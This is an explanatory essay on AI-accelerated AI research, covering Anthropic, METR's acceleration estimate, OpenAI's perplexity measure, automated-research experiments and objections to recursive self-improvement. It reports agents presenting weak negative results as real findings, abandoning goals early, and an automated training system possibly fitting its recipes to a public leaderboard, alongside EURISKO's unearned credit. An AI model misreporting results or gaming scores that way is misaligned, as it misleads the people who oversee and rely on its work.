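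## AI companies using AI to build the next AI

The agents that edit their own scaffolds don't change the language model inside them, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Their staff now use the current model for much of the work on the next one. If we treat a whole company as the self-modifying system, including its people, models, code and computers, it can change everything the agents couldn't, including the model's weights.

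The "self" in this case is a research process rather than a single program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, for a process in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. Good's 1965 idea also fits this reading. When Anthropic trains a new Claude model, the old model's weights stay the same, and the company's ability to build models improves.

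An AI company can change its models, training data, code and research methods. Its staff use benchmarks and their own judgement to decide which changes to keep. Very little is permanently fixed, but the company has a limited number of chips in any given month, and people still choose the goals.

### How much of the work Claude does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production and is probably a little low, because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Company leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

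The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

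In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, under human supervision. So a person still picks the task and checks the result.

Claude is strongest when someone else has set a clear goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

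Claude's research judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

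### Why a tenfold speed-up shrinks to less than fourfold

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 don't change, so the project now takes 28 days. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

If AI instantly did the work that takes up 80% of the time on a 100-day project, the rest would still take 20 days, so the project would be only five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. The 80% is a share of working time, not of the code. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

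The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls on Slack, estimated that the company's best unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive. METR thinks the company as a whole is moving about twice as fast as before. Amdahl's law shows how both estimates could be roughly right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes only about twice as fast. But METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered them with little effort.

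### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of combined benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

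METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of it, though METR calls that number very uncertain. On that estimate, of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2, so without AI's help Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

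Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. It did so because the details could help other companies speed up too.

The estimate could also be wrong for reasons METR points out. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Evidence for an earlier acceleration also depended on the measure. The research group Epoch AI dates that acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models, but found none on one of its four metrics, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

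Anthropic's own assessment had been more cautious. In August, the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR reviewed that assessment and thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Staff described AI as mainly an assistant, with some early signs of more independent work.

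### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

Benchmarks become less useful as models master them, so Jakub Pachocki proposed a longer-lasting measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. The measure is the average next-token error (−log of the probability of the right token), which language models learn to reduce in pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training. OpenAI measures it on part of its own code that it keeps out of training.

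On next-token prediction, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at each of these seemingly small steps.

OpenAI reports that the error fell much faster in 2026 than before. The contrast is so sharp partly because the error had changed little for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, but mostly through training after this first stage, and the measure doesn't capture those gains. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape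 of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, since the company used only a small amount of held-out data.

Even if the acceleration is entirely real, AI may not be its main cause. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In METR's account of Anthropic, by contrast, AI was the main cause. The companies may differ, and the two measures cover different parts of the work. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining, as it did in mathematics, as soon as 2027.

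### Research that agents could not do

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have beaten human experts at several research tasks with a fixed score, such as improving the tools and instructions of a system that runs experiments automatically. But much AI research has no such score, because researchers must also choose which ideas to test, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when to start again. Peer review is an unreliable way to judge this kind of work. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

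Kirgis and colleagues therefore chose reviewers who knew the questions especially well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing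 it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects using GPT-5.6 Sol with its own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But conclusions that don't follow from a paper's evidence are a flaw regardless of who reviews it.

An earlier Anthropic experiment had gone much better. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,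 so the agents could always measure their progress. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they did this badly.

Some tasks are hard for models even when they have a clear score. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had been optimising for almost two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise. METR estimated that human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1%, so people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. Companies have released stronger models since all of these tests, so the results are a better guide to what kind of work is hard than to what the best models can do now.

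### A-Evolve-Training and the five-level scale

The closest public example of AI running part of a laboratory's work by itself comes from Amazon. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe a system that improved a language model with 30 billion weights by changing how it trained after pretraining. The system worked in four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Eight identical agents start from the same base model and training code, which people have checked. One repeats the standard recipe to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the others each try a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data.
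2. The agents run the training jobs, fix whatever breaks and test the results.
3. Another agent summarises what happened and fetches the scores from a public leaderboard.
4. A "meta agent" uses the summary to rewrite the search policy for the next round. It can't edit the rules that govern its own work.

The final model scored 0.86 in a public contest on reasoning puzzles, placing eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87. Shi and colleagues describe the model's score as held-out, but the system checked the leaderboard between rounds, so it may have partly fitted its recipes to that test.

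Some recipes raised the system's internal score to a record 0.93 or 0.94, mainly by improving on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The meta agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. EURISKO never detected that H59 was getting credit it hadn't earned, and Lenat had to find this himself. However, the people who built Amazon's system had given it a second score and a fixed rule that the leaderboard score overrode the internal one.

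The system improved a training recipe, but it never used the newly trained model as the researcher in the next round. Shi and colleagues later ran it on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. They had no human result to compare with at those sizes, so the runs show only that the process works from start to finish.

A September 2026 paper by researchers in China proposes a scale for the progress of such systems toward "the last AI built by humans". Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the scale's five levels. People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to deal with them, until they can also improve their own method of improvement. The meta agent's revised search policy is a modest example of this last ability, but people supplied its fixed rules and starting code. Kayla Blomquist,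 an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, points out that the scale describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built.

### Will each improvement come sooner than the last?

Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to make a first improvement, and each later improvement of the same size takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7 and so on. Infinitely many of these steps would fit into a finite time:

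12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If each improvement instead takes 1.25 times as long as the last, the first four take 12, 15, 18.75 and 23.4 months. Progress never stops, but the laboratory makes only five improvements in the first ten years.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much faster each improvement makes the research, a factor s, and how much more research the next improvement needs because the easy ideas are gone, a factor d. Each step takes d/s times as long as the last. If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, each step takes 0.8 times as long, so progress speeds up. If s is 1.2 and d is 1.5, each step takes 1.25 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI speeds up the research in every round.

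The infinite series can't happen in reality, because training and testing a model always take some time. If no improvement can take less than a month, the speed-up in the first case ends after the twelfth improvement, about 56 months in. After that the laboratory makes one improvement a month, which would still be extremely fast.

METR found that Anthropic made about two years' progress in one, which suggests that the steps have recently been getting shorter. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further gains in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

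But we can't tell from a single doubling when the next one will come, and some of the inputs are growing too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it didn't rule out a contribution from growth itself. The extra chips come from outside the laboratory, and if the supply stopped growing, the same research might bring smaller improvements.

Running experiments could become the main bottleneck as AI gets faster at everything else, including coming up with ideas. Shi and colleagues estimate that each training run for their 30-billion-weight model cost about 1,000 times as much as one for a model the size of GPT-2, which researchers often use to test automated research. An agent can repeat a small model's run many times to check whether a gain is real, but each repeat with a large model requires another expensive training run.

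Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction builds up as models get more complex. Business Standard reports that he doubts a company would hand an AI the billions of dollars that a leading model costs to train. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts had predicted. The length still grew, though, and growth can fall short of a very fast forecast without slowing down.

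On balance, the evidence favours shrinking steps for the next year or so, but it is little guide to how long that would last. Finding out would require laboratories to publish how much progress they make per unit of compute over several generations of models, and how much of the research AI did.

### Bentley's and Salvaggio's objections

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to think an AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself. He notes that programs have improved themselves through evolution and feedback for decades. Doing the research for a more powerful successor is much harder, and AI still depends on human expertise and physical equipment. Bentley thinks a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real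 world.

This objection is strong against a program that improves forever on its own, but weaker against a laboratory, which already has experts, buys new chips and sees how its products perform in use. Some gains don't need better hardware, because a better training method can get more out of the same chips. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve has also contributed to chip design, and the start-up Ricursive Intelligence wants to use AI to cut the time it takes to design a chip from one or two years to days. Factories would still have to make the chips, which is one reason to expect that physical limits will eventually determine how fast AI improves.

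Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within five to ten years, but he takes the problem of real-world testing seriously. Outside games, mathematics and code, there is no quick, objective way to check results. This may matter less for building AI than for most other work, because so much of AI development is code.

Human expertise is the hardest part to replace. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that improving components under human direction is completely different from building a process that sustains itself. The paper compares this with attempts to create life from ordinary chemistry, which in 70 years have produced many of the parts but not a living thing. It predicts that people will remain the source of fundamentally new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future.

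Anthropic replies that such ideas are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work, enough to speed up research greatly. Amdahl's law limits this speed-up, because the work that people still do would limit the overall rate of progress. Anthropic also suspects that good research judgement is just another skill that models lack until they learn it.

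Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Every automatic improvement loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement, and Salvaggio thinks current models can't produce good enough signals for all parts of their own development. He also argues that METR's measures favour tasks with answers a program can check, which are the tasks recent training rewards. Improvement on those tasks doesn't mean a model is getting better at deciding what to research.

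Salvaggio's other worry is a lack of variety. He expects many copies of one model that keep learning from each other's work to end up like a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces nothing but a howl. His main example is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents stuck with failing ideas.

People who expect rapid acceleration think these weaknesses will soon disappear. Salvaggio cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AIs "as good as the best humans at AI research" were a couple of months away. The mathematical results of 2026 give this view some support, although a proof checker gives a much clearer signal than AI researchers usually get.

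Salvaggio's feedback argument applies best to a closed system. Amazon's agents overcame a misleading internal score because they could compare it with an external one. A laboratory has many such external checks, including its staff, its customers and new benchmarks. Some of the most important come from the people who now choose the problems and decide which results to trust. A company that removed them to eliminate the bottleneck would need another way to detect errors in its own measurements.
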